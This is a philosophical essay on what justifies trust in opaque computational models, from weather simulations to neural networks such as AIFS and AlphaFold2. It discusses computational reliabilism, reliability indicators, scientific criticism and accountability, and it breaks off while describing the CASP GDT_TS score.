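# Trusting opaque models through the institutions and practices that produce them

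## What does it mean to trust a model that nobody can check step by step?

Much of modern science depends on computer models whose calculations are too long for any person to check. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and nuclear weapons laboratories all use them. Philosophers call such calculations epistemically opaque, and for about twenty years they have disagreed over what justifies belief in the results. Some argue that the justification comes from how the models are made, including the standards of the makers' discipline, the track record of their code and the criticism it receives from rivals. The same question now arises for AI models, the strongest of which come from a few companies that keep much about them secret.

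### Simulations and trained networks

A computer simulation, in the narrow sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), is a program that works out step by step, and only approximately, how a mathematical model behaves. Weather forecasting is one of the oldest examples. Physics supplies seven equations for seven quantities: the three components of the wind, pressure, density, temperature and humidity. Nobody can solve these equations exactly. Forecasters therefore lay a grid over the atmosphere, store a set of numbers for each grid point, and advance the numbers through time in short steps. Lynch, in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, sets out one rule for doing so, the leapfrog scheme:

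Q(next) = Q(previous) + 2Δt × F(now)

Here Q is one quantity at one grid point, such as the temperature over Dublin, Δt is the length of the time step, and F is the rate of change that the equations give for the current state of the atmosphere. The computer applies the rule at every point, then repeats this with the new values until it reaches the forecast date.

Building a weather model takes a good deal of judgement. If the time step is too long for the grid spacing, errors grow until they make the forecast useless. Some processes, such as cloud formation, are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas whose constants do not all come from theory.

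Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, did such a calculation by hand during the First World War and published it in 1922. His predicted change in pressure was about a hundred times too large, mainly because his starting data were poor; Lynch judges the method itself sound. The first computer forecasts, in 1950, used a single layer of atmosphere, grid points about 700 kilometres apart and a time step of three hours. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 states, now uses a 9-kilometre grid with 137 vertical levels and runs the forecast 51 times with slight variations. According to ECMWF's own history of its modelling, this produces 452 billion values for a single moment of simulated time. A person reading one value a second, day and night, would need about 14,000 years to read them all.

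A trained neural network produces a forecast differently, through a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The weights come from training rather than theory. A program feeds in recorded examples, compares the network's output with what actually happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In February 2025, ECMWF began running such a network, the AIFS, daily alongside its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Both systems start from the same observations, but the AIFS uses weights fitted to past weather instead of laws of physics written into its code. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the network is trained to advance the atmosphere from one recorded state to the next, and that in use it takes each prediction as the starting point for the next.

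ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that its learned weather model's medium-range errors are 5 to 15% below those of its physics-based system for most variables. However, learned weather models depend mostly on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and on analyses from that same physics-based system, as *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges.

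Large language models are also neural networks, trained mostly on text. Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Their builders did not write down the models' behaviour as equations, just as ECMWF did not write down the weights of the AIFS by hand.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the term "epistemic opacity" into the debate with his 2004 book on computational science, *Extending Ourselves*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies two causes he had in mind. A computation may be too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. Weather simulation is a clear example of the first.

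Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definitions of opacity that philosophers still use. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything in it that bears on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Ordinary opacity is common and often curable. Bookbinding, for example, is opaque to most people until they take a course in it. Essential opacity comes from the limits of human beings in general, so a cleverer person could not overcome it.

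Adding more people doesn't make it possible to check a large simulation step by step either. Humphreys compares simulation with a very long proof that several mathematicians divide among themselves. None of them understands the whole proof, but each part is understood by at least one of them, whereas most of the individual steps in a large simulation are not understood by anyone.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, restate the definition in terms of justification. They treat the relevant elements of a computation as the steps of an argument for its result, and they describe two ways a person can fail to know those steps. The person may lack access to them, because the machine produces and discards them too quickly, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check each one against the rules in the time available. Their final wording joins the two failures with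 "and", but either must be enough to make a computation opaque. A complete printout of the arithmetic behind one weather forecast would give access to every step, and the forecast would be just as opaque as before. They use "impossible" to mean impossible for people with limited time, space and mental capacity, and leave aside what an ideal reasoner might manage.

Their example of a transparent program is "hello world", the beginner's exercise that prints a greeting. A programmer who understands the machine's circuits and writes the exercise in machine code can give a reason for everything that happens. A program that applies the leapfrog rule might fit on a page, and its author could justify every line. But running it on a million grid points for a thousand time steps takes a billion updates. Even an author who knows the program thoroughly cannot check them all, because at one a second that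 would take more than thirty years.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises three kinds of transparency distinguished by the philosopher Kathleen Creel: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how a particular run went on particular hardware with particular data. The leapfrog program's algorithm and code are transparent, but its run is opaque.

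Neural networks are even harder to understand. Engineers know the training algorithm and can read the code, but what the network has learned is in its weights, and a list of weights does not explain why a given input produces a given output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this prediction opacity and distinguishes it from learning opacity, the difficulty of understanding how training arrived at those weights. In 2017, Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado also raised the possibility, discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), that a network's internal representations correspond to no concept that people have words for. If so, even someone with enough time to follow all the arithmetic might not know what it represented.

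Simulations, like neural networks, can be poorly understood. Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who studies climate modelling, observes that climate modellers do not always know which features of their models account for the models' successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the same holds for simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way.

Julian Newman, another philosopher, thinks the problem is exaggerated. In his view, opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and well-designed programs are not opaque because they are divided into separate modules, which makes errors easier to find and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering creates opacity of its own, since the point of a module is that its users can ignore what goes on inside. That answer seems only half convincing, because anyone who wants to can read the code inside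 a module. But Newman's remedy does not shorten the computation, and even a well-organised weather model performs more steps than anyone can check.

### Complexity and secrecy

So far the obstacle has been complexity. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article that Doboszewski and Elder cite, distinguished three sources of opacity: the system's scale and complexity, the observer's lack of technical training, and corporate or state secrecy. Training can fix the second, at least in part. Complexity and secrecy need more care, because people often use "black box" for both without distinguishing them.

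COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Outsiders cannot examine it, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. The AIFS is closer to the opposite case, because ECMWF offers it as an open model but its complexity makes it opaque to everyone, including ECMWF's own staff. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in principle, to developers as well as users, in core aspects of its training and functioning.

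Secrecy, by contrast, affects only outsiders. The owner can end it by publishing, or a court or legislature can order disclosure. In Humphreys's terms, secrecy produces ordinary opacity, which depends on who is asking and when, while complexity on this scale produces essential opacity. A frontier model whose developer withholds the weights and training data is opaque to outsiders in both ways, and publishing them would remove only the secrecy.

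Secrecy about a model matters even though full disclosure would still leave nobody able to follow its computation. If complexity forces people to judge a model by how its makers built and tested it, they need to know what data went into it, which tests it failed, who reviewed it and what the reviewers objected to, and secrecy hides this evidence too.

### Warrant, reliance and testing

Warrant is what makes it reasonable to believe a result. Someone who believes tomorrow will be sunny because they have planned a picnic has no warrant for that belief, even if the sun comes out.

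To rely on something is to count on it to work, which does not require certainty. In Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports, to rely on an event is to plan on the supposition that it will happen. Most philosophers hold that trust involves something more. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the reaction that is appropriate when it fails. A person can betray someone, but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint its owner. In this strict sense, people rely on a weather model and may trust the forecasters who run it. Writers on simulation often use the word more loosely and speak of trusting results, and philosophers dispute whether warranted reliance on a model needs an accountable person behind it.

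Modellers tend to talk about verification and validation. Verification is checking that a program solves its equations or carries out its algorithm correctly. A modeller can run the program on a simple case with a known exact solution, or make the grid finer and see whether the output stops changing much. Validation is checking a model's results against the part of the world it is meant to represent, for a stated use. The use matters because a model that gets monthly rainfall right may be worthless for predicting tomorrow's thunderstorm. Both checks tend to be hardest to do where people need them most, because scientists often simulate when exact solutions are unavailable and observations are sparse.

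Winsberg doubts that verification and validation can be cleanly separated. Modellers sometimes choose equations partly because the errors in them cancel errors introduced by the grid, and it is then hard to say what it would mean to verify the solution separately from validating the equations. Neural networks make the distinction hard to apply for a different reason. One can verify that the code carries out the training procedure and the arithmetic correctly, but there is no equation of the weather, or of good legal advice, whose true solution the network is supposed to approach, so trust in it depends almost entirely on validation. This is tolerable for the AIFS, because its forecasts can be compared with the actual weather every day. Validation is harder for frontier models, because people use them for so many purposes that it is difficult even to state what they should be validated for.

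Neither kind of check requires anyone to go through the computation step by step, and doing so guarantees little about the result. Richardson worked out his weather forecast by hand, and a patient reader could have checked every step, but the answer was wrong by a factor of a hundred. Today's forecasts are useful more than a week ahead, even though nobody can check them that way.

Durán and Formanek's account, computational reliabilism, holds that the grounds for calling a simulation reliable must come from outside it. Others, including Christoph Hubig and Andreas Kaminski, hold that trust in a simulation is trust in the modellers' skill and practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that a theory of simulation has to explain how a scientist with an opaque model differs from a believer with an oracle. Believers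 are confident too, and an oracle can have a long tradition behind it. Can facts about who made a model, and how, justify belief in its results when nobody can inspect the computation? Which of those facts would an oracle lack?

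## How can the practices behind a model justify belief in its results?

### Credentials earned through use

One answer starts from the techniques that modellers use. Winsberg (2003), in *Simulated Experiments*, takes the example of a shock wave that hits a bubble of gas at supersonic speed. Theory supplies equations for the flow, but modellers can solve them exactly only in very simple cases, so they lay a grid over the gas. The important effects around the shock happen over distances far smaller than a grid cell. To capture them, modellers put something into the model that contradicts the theory. They often use artificial viscosity, which makes the simulated gas stickier near the shock than real gas is. This spreads the shock over a few grid cells, so the computer can handle it.

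Modellers cannot use theory to justify a step that contradicts it, nor can they use data where measurements are scarce. Winsberg argues that they can rely on a technique's track record. Modellers have used artificial viscosity since about 1950, compared the results with experiments and exact solutions, and learned where it goes wrong. Winsberg borrows the idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that laboratory techniques develop partly independently of theory. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Winsberg writes that such techniques can supply "independent warrant for belief in the models they are used to build". Earlier uses of its techniques therefore give a new simulation some support before anyone compares its results with data.

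How much support a model inherits from the practices behind it depends on how closely the new problem resembles the old ones, and modellers are often unsure how close that resemblance is. Credentials also help little when respectable simulations disagree. Fields (2014) argues in *When Simulations Conflict* that Winsberg's principles of model-building are not enough to validate results in such cases.

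Julian Newman (2015) rejects the idea of credentials more bluntly in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*. Much simulation code contains kludges, botched pieces of program that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and Newman says that a kludge's place in a model's history is "in no sense a credential". Code can last a long time because it is too entangled to repair. He cites a study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial program that went through six releases in 17 years. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults in a single component, and they were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release.

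Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg argued that climate modellers cannot trace a model's failures to particular parts, because the parts interact so closely and contain so many kludges and inherited features. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, replies that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering. Designers who take short cuts early on incur "technical debt", which later leads to errors and maintenance work.

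Durán and Formanek objected that Newman's remedy, dividing programs into modules, hides detail. Imbert (2019), in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, gives more practical reasons for doubt. Modules help only if people can check that each one works, and modules often come from libraries whose limits their users do not know. Keeping a program tidy is also expensive, and scientists have other uses for the money. Still, if good engineering makes errors easier to catch, evidence about how a team built its code is also evidence about the code's results. Newman's argument therefore supports judging simulations by the practices behind them. It is less helpful for neural networks, because no engineer divided the weights into parts with known functions.

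### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek build a more general account on process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman published in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works, so someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree ahead without knowing any optics. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too. That would not follow if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck.

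The version for simulations changes only the process:

If a person's belief about a simulation's results comes from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified.

A reliable simulation is one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody has to survey its steps, so opacity is no longer an obstacle to justified belief. The difficulty is now to show that the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of support:

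- Verification and validation. Modellers check the code, but also the particular calculation, including its input data, its numerical error and their own handling of the output. They also have to judge whether a model that matches existing measurements will hold under the conditions of its intended use.
- Robustness, meaning that differently built models give the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. A team that simulates a communications network, for example, can arrange it as a ring or a star, and it can draw on what earlier teams learned from both designs.
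- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible. They include people who know the theory but not the code, and the reverse.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a weak source of justification because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger because these rest on mathematics, but they offer no way to measure the difference. They also concede that climate scientists have to rely more on expertise than on validation because data are scarce. This is awkward because it means people depend most on the weaker source where the stronger ones are hardest to get.

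Durán and Formanek set a stricter standard for scientists than Goldman's theory does. In that theory, a pupil who learns arithmetic from a good textbook is justified in believing it, even if the pupil cannot show that the textbook is good. Durán and Formanek think this is too lax for science, because it cannot explain why scientists bother with verification or how they should choose between ways of doing it. They give the example of a simulation of housing segregation that starts by placing households at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results are untrustworthy however sound the rest of the model is. They therefore set two standards. Scientists need not justify every step of the computation, but they must be able to give reasons for thinking that their checks on it are reliable. An oracle's followers could meet the first standard as easily as anyone,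 but to meet the second they would have to explain why their ways of checking prophecies tend to catch the false ones.

### Durán's three types of indicator

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it, and he counts the people and practices around the program as part of the system. He defines reliability as the system's tendency to give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever arise. Evidence of this tendency comes from reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types.

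The first type is technical performance, which includes accuracy, benchmark results, data handling, choice of architecture, treatment of errors and past failures. For example, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses in the 1980s after inadequate software testing. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming anyone.

The second is scientific practice, which concerns whether the system draws on established knowledge and whether people with the right expertise helped build it. Durán's example is a drug-discovery system from the company BenevolentAI, which combines biomedical data with known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. He contrasts it with an imaginary rival that only finds patterns in data. He thinks that if both recommended the same drug, researchers would have better reason to believe BenevolentAI's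 system.

Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability, in which people try to replicate a system's outputs, compare them with what is already known, and argue about them. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used BenevolentAI's system to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Favalli, another researcher, objected that the drug also blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses, so it might expose some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, to other infections. Richardson's team largely accepted this limit and continued, and according to Durán further laboratory tests supported their claim. In his view the debate settled how much evidence the claim needed and which errors researchers could tolerate.

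The phrase "social construction" could mean that acceptance by a community makes a system reliable, or that scrutiny by a community is evidence of its reliability. Durán takes no firm position on how indicators confer reliability, but the distinction matters. Acceptance cannot make a wrong forecast right, and oracles were widely accepted too. Scrutiny can be evidence of reliability because it can also count against the system. Favalli's objection concerned how the drug acts in the body, and tests could have shown that the objection was fatal to the proposal. Still, this episode provides more evidence about baricitinib than about the program. Once tests supported the drug, researchers had reason to believe in it regardless of what had suggested it. Learning whether the program is reliable would require following many of its suggestions and counting how many survive testing.

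Durán's other medical example makes a stronger case for scrutiny. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted the risks facing pneumonia patients and rated people with asthma as low-risk. These patients did do well in the records, but because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A doctor who used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have sent home patients who needed that care. Testing the network on more of the same records would not have exposed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern. Finding it required people who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

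### An accurate classifier that nobody should believe

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that it would rank a random photograph from the "criminal" group as more likely to be criminal than a random one from the other group. Durán mistakenly takes this score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time.

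As a check, Wu and Zhang then assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what a coin toss would give. This suggests that the original result was not an artefact of the method and that the two sets of photographs really did differ, but it does not show that the difference had anything to do with criminality. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes "shortcuts", in which a network succeeds by using irrelevant features of its data. For example, a network that looks for cancer in medical images may be using non-medical information accidentally left in them. Wu and Zhang took account of lighting, angle and clothing, but nobody can list in advance every way two collections of photographs might differ.

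According to Durán, the network does well on the first type of indicator and fails on the second. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the program is not connected to any research on these. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He adds that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well while being wrong about how the planets move.

Durán goes further and says that Wu and Zhang's belief is unjustified however accurate the network is. That is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the network gave true answers in nearly all relevant cases, it would be reliable by his own definition, with or without a theory of crime. Ptolemy's tables predicted where Mars would appear in the sky fairly well, even though his theory of the planets was false. The lack of any link to criminology is better understood as evidence that the network would not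 succeed on photographs unlike those in the collection.

The share of the network's flags that are correct also depends on how common convictions are among the people it is used on. Suppose the network classified 90% of each group correctly. In a collection where about 40% of the people are "criminals", roughly 85% of its flags would be correct. If someone then used it on 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 had convictions, it would flag 90 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900. Only one flag in twelve would be correct, although its accuracy on each group had not changed.

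### Which past cases count

Any output belongs to many classes of cases, and a system can be reliable over one class and unreliable over another. A reliabilist theory has to specify which class matters, and epistemologists call this the generality problem. Neither Goldman's theory nor the version for simulations solves it. Durán refers to an "appropriate range of cases" but doesn't specify what makes a range appropriate.

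IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows how much can depend on the choice. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Disagreement with doctors doesn't prove that a program is wrong, since practice differs between countries. But a hospital in Copenhagen could not assume from the American record that the program would do as well there.

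Counting correct outputs also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Humphreys pointed out that a system's errors can be too rare to affect its success rate but still serious enough to matter. The Therac-25 treated many patients correctly, so it would have looked reliable on a simple count.

In practice, modellers handle this by validating a model for a stated use. They say in advance what the model is for, what conditions it must cover and how large an error they can accept, and then check the model against cases of that kind. Someone still has to judge whether a new case is of the same kind, but stating the use in advance stops people from seeing the results first and then choosing the class of cases that makes the model look best.

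### Where the chain of support ends

Durán and Formanek's demand for reasons leads to a regress. If a simulation is credible because reliable methods support it, something must support those methods, and so on. They raise the question in a footnote and say they cannot answer it. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Those are good reasons for the physicist only because somebody checked the proof.

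Duede thinks scientists can reasonably trust a simulation even though nobody can follow the whole run, because they can justify its equations and numerical methods from well-established principles and check that the program implements them. He argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits none of the familiar patterns of justification.

The obvious reason to rely on a network is its track record, but Duede concludes that a good test score is not enough by itself. Developers test a network on examples they kept out of training, but these normally come from the same source as the training data. Networks that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in use. The test may also contain very few examples of rare cases that still occur often enough in the world to matter.

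Scientists can rely on a Geiger counter because a physical process ties it to the world. Radiation frees electrons in the tube, and these free others until there is a measurable charge. Scientists can rely on an instrument like this without understanding the process, as seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Duede argues that a trained network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates, so it has no such direct causal tie to what it describes. Scientists also can't rely on it as they do on a simulation, because they don't know what principles its weights embody or when those principles apply.

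The remaining comparison is with human experts. Scientists believe an expert because they think the expert has good reasons, which other experts could examine. Duede supposes for the sake of argument that a network has reasons for its outputs, but even then, nobody can evaluate them. Current methods of explanation estimate how an output would change if the input changed slightly, and people must guess the reasons from that.

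Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out, and he sees promise in studying trained networks by experiment. His argument against track records seems too sweeping, though. Early astronomers learned the limits of their telescopes by testing them, and people can learn much about a network the same way if they keep testing it on the cases they use it for, as ECMWF can with the AIFS. The argument is much stronger where the cases that matter are rare or unlike the tests. In those cases, simulation modellers can fall back on theory, but the users of a network depend far more on the competence and honesty of the people who built and tested it.

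### What makes criticism effective

If that dependence is to be reasonable, it matters how well the community criticises its own work. The philosopher Helen Longino gave the best-known account of this in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argues that scientists need background assumptions to connect data with hypotheses, and that people rarely notice their own. Other people, with different assumptions, have to point them out. She sets four conditions for a community in which this works:

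- Venues. There are recognised public places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and criticism there earns something like the respect that original research does.
- Uptake. The community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Letting critics speak and then ignoring them is not enough.
- Shared standards. Critics and defenders accept some of the same public standards, so a critic can show that a claim fails by a measure its defenders recognise.
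- Equality of intellectual authority. An argument counts for its merits, and no view wins because its supporters have more power. In her later book Longino calls this equality "tempered", since people differ in what they know.

The baricitinib debate did fairly well on the first two criteria, since Favalli had somewhere to publish the objection and Richardson's team changed its claim in response. An oracle would fail, however long its tradition, if only its priests could interpret the prophecies and they never had to withdraw one. This distinguishes the oracle's followers from a working group of climate modellers, even if nobody can follow the computation.

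Longino's four conditions come in degrees, and no community meets them fully. They also concern how people treat criticism once somebody makes it, so a community could do well on all four and still miss an error that nobody was in a position to see.

### Confident together and wrong

Random numbers, which Durán and Formanek used to illustrate the chain of support, are a weak point in it. Many simulations need huge quantities of them, and most scientists get them from standard software libraries. Imbert collects evidence that the generators in these libraries were often poor. In 2004 the physicist Joel Heinrich reported serious defects in the generators of standard programming libraries and a major bug in a library for high-energy physics. Three years later Makoto Matsumoto and colleagues showed that 40 of the 58 generators in the GNU Scientific Library had defects in the way they started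 up.

Users can also misuse a good random number generator, commonly by seeding it from the computer's clock. When scientists launch thousands of jobs at once, many start at the same moment and repeat the same calculations, so the results look statistically stronger than they are. Wide use is a poor sign of a library's quality when its users have neither the expertise nor the occasion to test it. A scientist who chose one of these libraries because everyone else used it therefore had weak evidence of its quality, despite its seemingly long history of successful implementations.

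Even people who want to check a result often cannot. Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting tried to repeat the research in 601 computer science papers from respected conferences and journals, and Imbert reports that 47% were not repeatable. Those results may still be true, but readers did not have what they needed to find out.

Imbert gives several reasons why failures in simulation stay hidden. A program with an error usually still produces numbers, which may look plausible. Outsiders often cannot see the code. When a result looks wrong, it is hard to tell which part of a long process caused the problem. Scientists also gain little from exposing other people's mistakes, so they may leave a suspicious result alone. A lack of criticism is therefore good evidence for a model only if competent people had access to it and something to gain by finding fault with it.

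He recommends that journals require authors to describe the random-number generators they used, which would also teach authors that the choice matters. He also suggests that papers based on simulations could state who carried out each crucial part of the work and who vouches for it, as some medical and scientific journals already require for research by large teams.

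## Must there be an accountable person behind a model?

Imbert's suggestion that named people should vouch for each part of a simulation assumes that somebody can. This is doubtful for neural networks, because even the developers cannot explain in detail why a network gives the outputs it does. Since 2023 philosophers have argued over whether science can do without someone who can vouch for a model. One of them cites AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, as evidence that it can.

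### Trust between scientists

In a large experiment, one person may build the detector, another write the software and a third do the statistics, and none of them could vouch for the whole result. John Hardwig opened the philosophical discussion of such cases in 1985. In his view, either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it despite trusting colleagues instead of having much of the evidence. In 1991 he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

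Scientists trust their colleagues in the strict sense, rather than just relying on them as they would on a thermometer, because a colleague who invents data betrays the team. Karen Frost-Arnold points out that scientists who share unpublished work also have to trust their colleagues not to steal it. Torsten Wilholt adds that research involves value judgements. Someone who sorts tissue samples, for example, has to decide how much evidence is enough to call one cancerous. Requiring less evidence misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms, and everyone who uses the results depends on that choice being acceptable.

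Scientists do not trust one another blindly, however. Susann Wagenknecht, who studied how research groups work, calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque when the scientist lacks the expertise to check the colleague's work. Communities manage this dependence through training, peer review and records that let other experts retrace the work. Sanford Goldberg describes a wide network of people who "police" the community. But this policing also requires some trust, as Kristina Rolin and others argue, because reviewers have to read carefully and scientists have to keep honest records in their laboratory notebooks.

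In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) calls this family of positions the necessary trust view. She accepts it but argues that it cannot account for science that relies on opaque AI.

### Koskinen's argument

Her argument has four steps:

1. Scientists depend on work they cannot check. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust people who can answer for the work.
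2. Instruments cannot answer for anything. Scientists may rely on an instrument they do not understand only if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted.
3. Many AI systems are essentially opaque, so nobody understands them in this way, including their developers.
4. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for these systems, and the necessary trust view does not cover research that relies on them.

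The second step fits ordinary engineering well. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, and a biologist who knows no optics can trust the makers of the microscope.

Koskinen argues that philosophers have no good account of why scientists may rely on AI, but she does not conclude that scientists should stop using it. She exempts cases in which a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means, as happened with baricitinib. She also sets trade secrets aside, because she is concerned with opacity that no disclosure could remove.

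She agrees that computational reliabilism describes what scientists do with opaque programs, but objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance and has no place for responsibility. One of her examples is a printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. It looks to people like a small psychedelic jumble of colours, but image classifiers label a photograph containing it as a toaster, almost regardless of what else is there. It is not entirely clear why the patch works so well. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler error, and nobody knows the classifier well enough to say what to look for.

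The scientist and the AI system might count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Palermos and Pritchard hold that a person and a tool can form such an agent, provided the person can respond when something goes wrong. The toaster example suggests that users of an opaque classifier often cannot respond in this way. Andy Clark drops the condition, arguing that people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too, since historians do not accept recollections as evidence without question.

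The third step is weak if understanding means following the computation, because then nobody can be accountable for a weather model either. The argument is stronger if understanding means being able to justify a model's principles, which Duede thinks modellers can do for a simulation. Nobody chose the criteria a trained classifier uses to sort images, and often nobody can state them.

### What a developer has to understand

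The philosopher Uwe Peters has replied to Koskinen twice. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) first points out that much machine learning is not opaque. Scientists can read a decision tree, and simple models like this often predict as well as complex ones. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for this, but her claim is about structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. It applies less well to photographs or free text.

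Peters mainly objects to the link between responsibility and understanding. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding how it works inside, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it is reliable and its design follows accepted procedures. Peters thinks the first meaning is far too demanding. Parents are answerable for the damage a three-year-old does, though they often have no idea why the child did it. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody, not even the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions. Peters also worries that the standard would let companies disown a product by pointing out that nobody understands it.

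The example of the child does not give Peters's argument enough support. It shows that people can be liable for something they do not understand, but a parent's duty to pay for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen draws a similar distinction in a rejoinder that Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She holds that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for their tools, but that they lack "informed epistemic responsibility" because they cannot explain on request on what basis the system classified a particular case.

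Koskinen had already answered the comparison with human minds in her first article. She argues that it doesn't matter how a scientist arrived at an idea, because the justification is separate and public. A mathematician may find a proof in a dream, and other mathematicians can still check it. But when a network has classified a million images, there may be no separate justification to check.

In his second reply, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. When asked for her reasons, she cites plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans and her record of correct diagnoses. Peters argues that developers can supply much the same for a network. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to an output. Developers can test those estimates by masking the features a tool highlights and checking whether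 the network's performance drops. No single tool is foolproof, so he recommends using several and seeing whether they agree.

He then lists what developers must do to deserve scientists' trust. Their models must be accurate, and the relevant AI experts must verify and validate them. Developers must involve scientific experts in designing the models, and they must monitor the models' performance. Explanations of outputs must be understandable, consistent and faithful enough for the purpose, and what counts as enough may depend on what is at stake in the study. On this view, trust comes in degrees, and research that uses opaque AI may deserve somewhat less trust than research done by people alone.

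The radiologist's first reason is a good one because a colleague can look at the same plaques and disagree. A highlighted region is equally useful if experts can tell whether it is medically relevant. But if the network responds to a texture that means nothing to any doctor, the highlighting shows where it responded without giving anyone a reason to accept the diagnosis. The only reason left is the network's past success, and relying on that requires someone to have tested the network properly.

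### AlphaFold2 and the blind test

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that proper testing is enough. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a neural network built by Google's DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring the shape by experiment is slow. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where, since the early 1970s, biologists have deposited the structures they measure.

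Biologists could test such programs long before DeepMind became interested in them. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have collected protein structures that laboratories have recently measured but not yet made public. They send the competing groups only the amino-acid sequences. Assessors then compare the groups' predictions with the measurements. As long as nobody leaks the structures, no competitor can train a program on them or adjust a prediction to fit them.

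The main score is called GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as they can and count the amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

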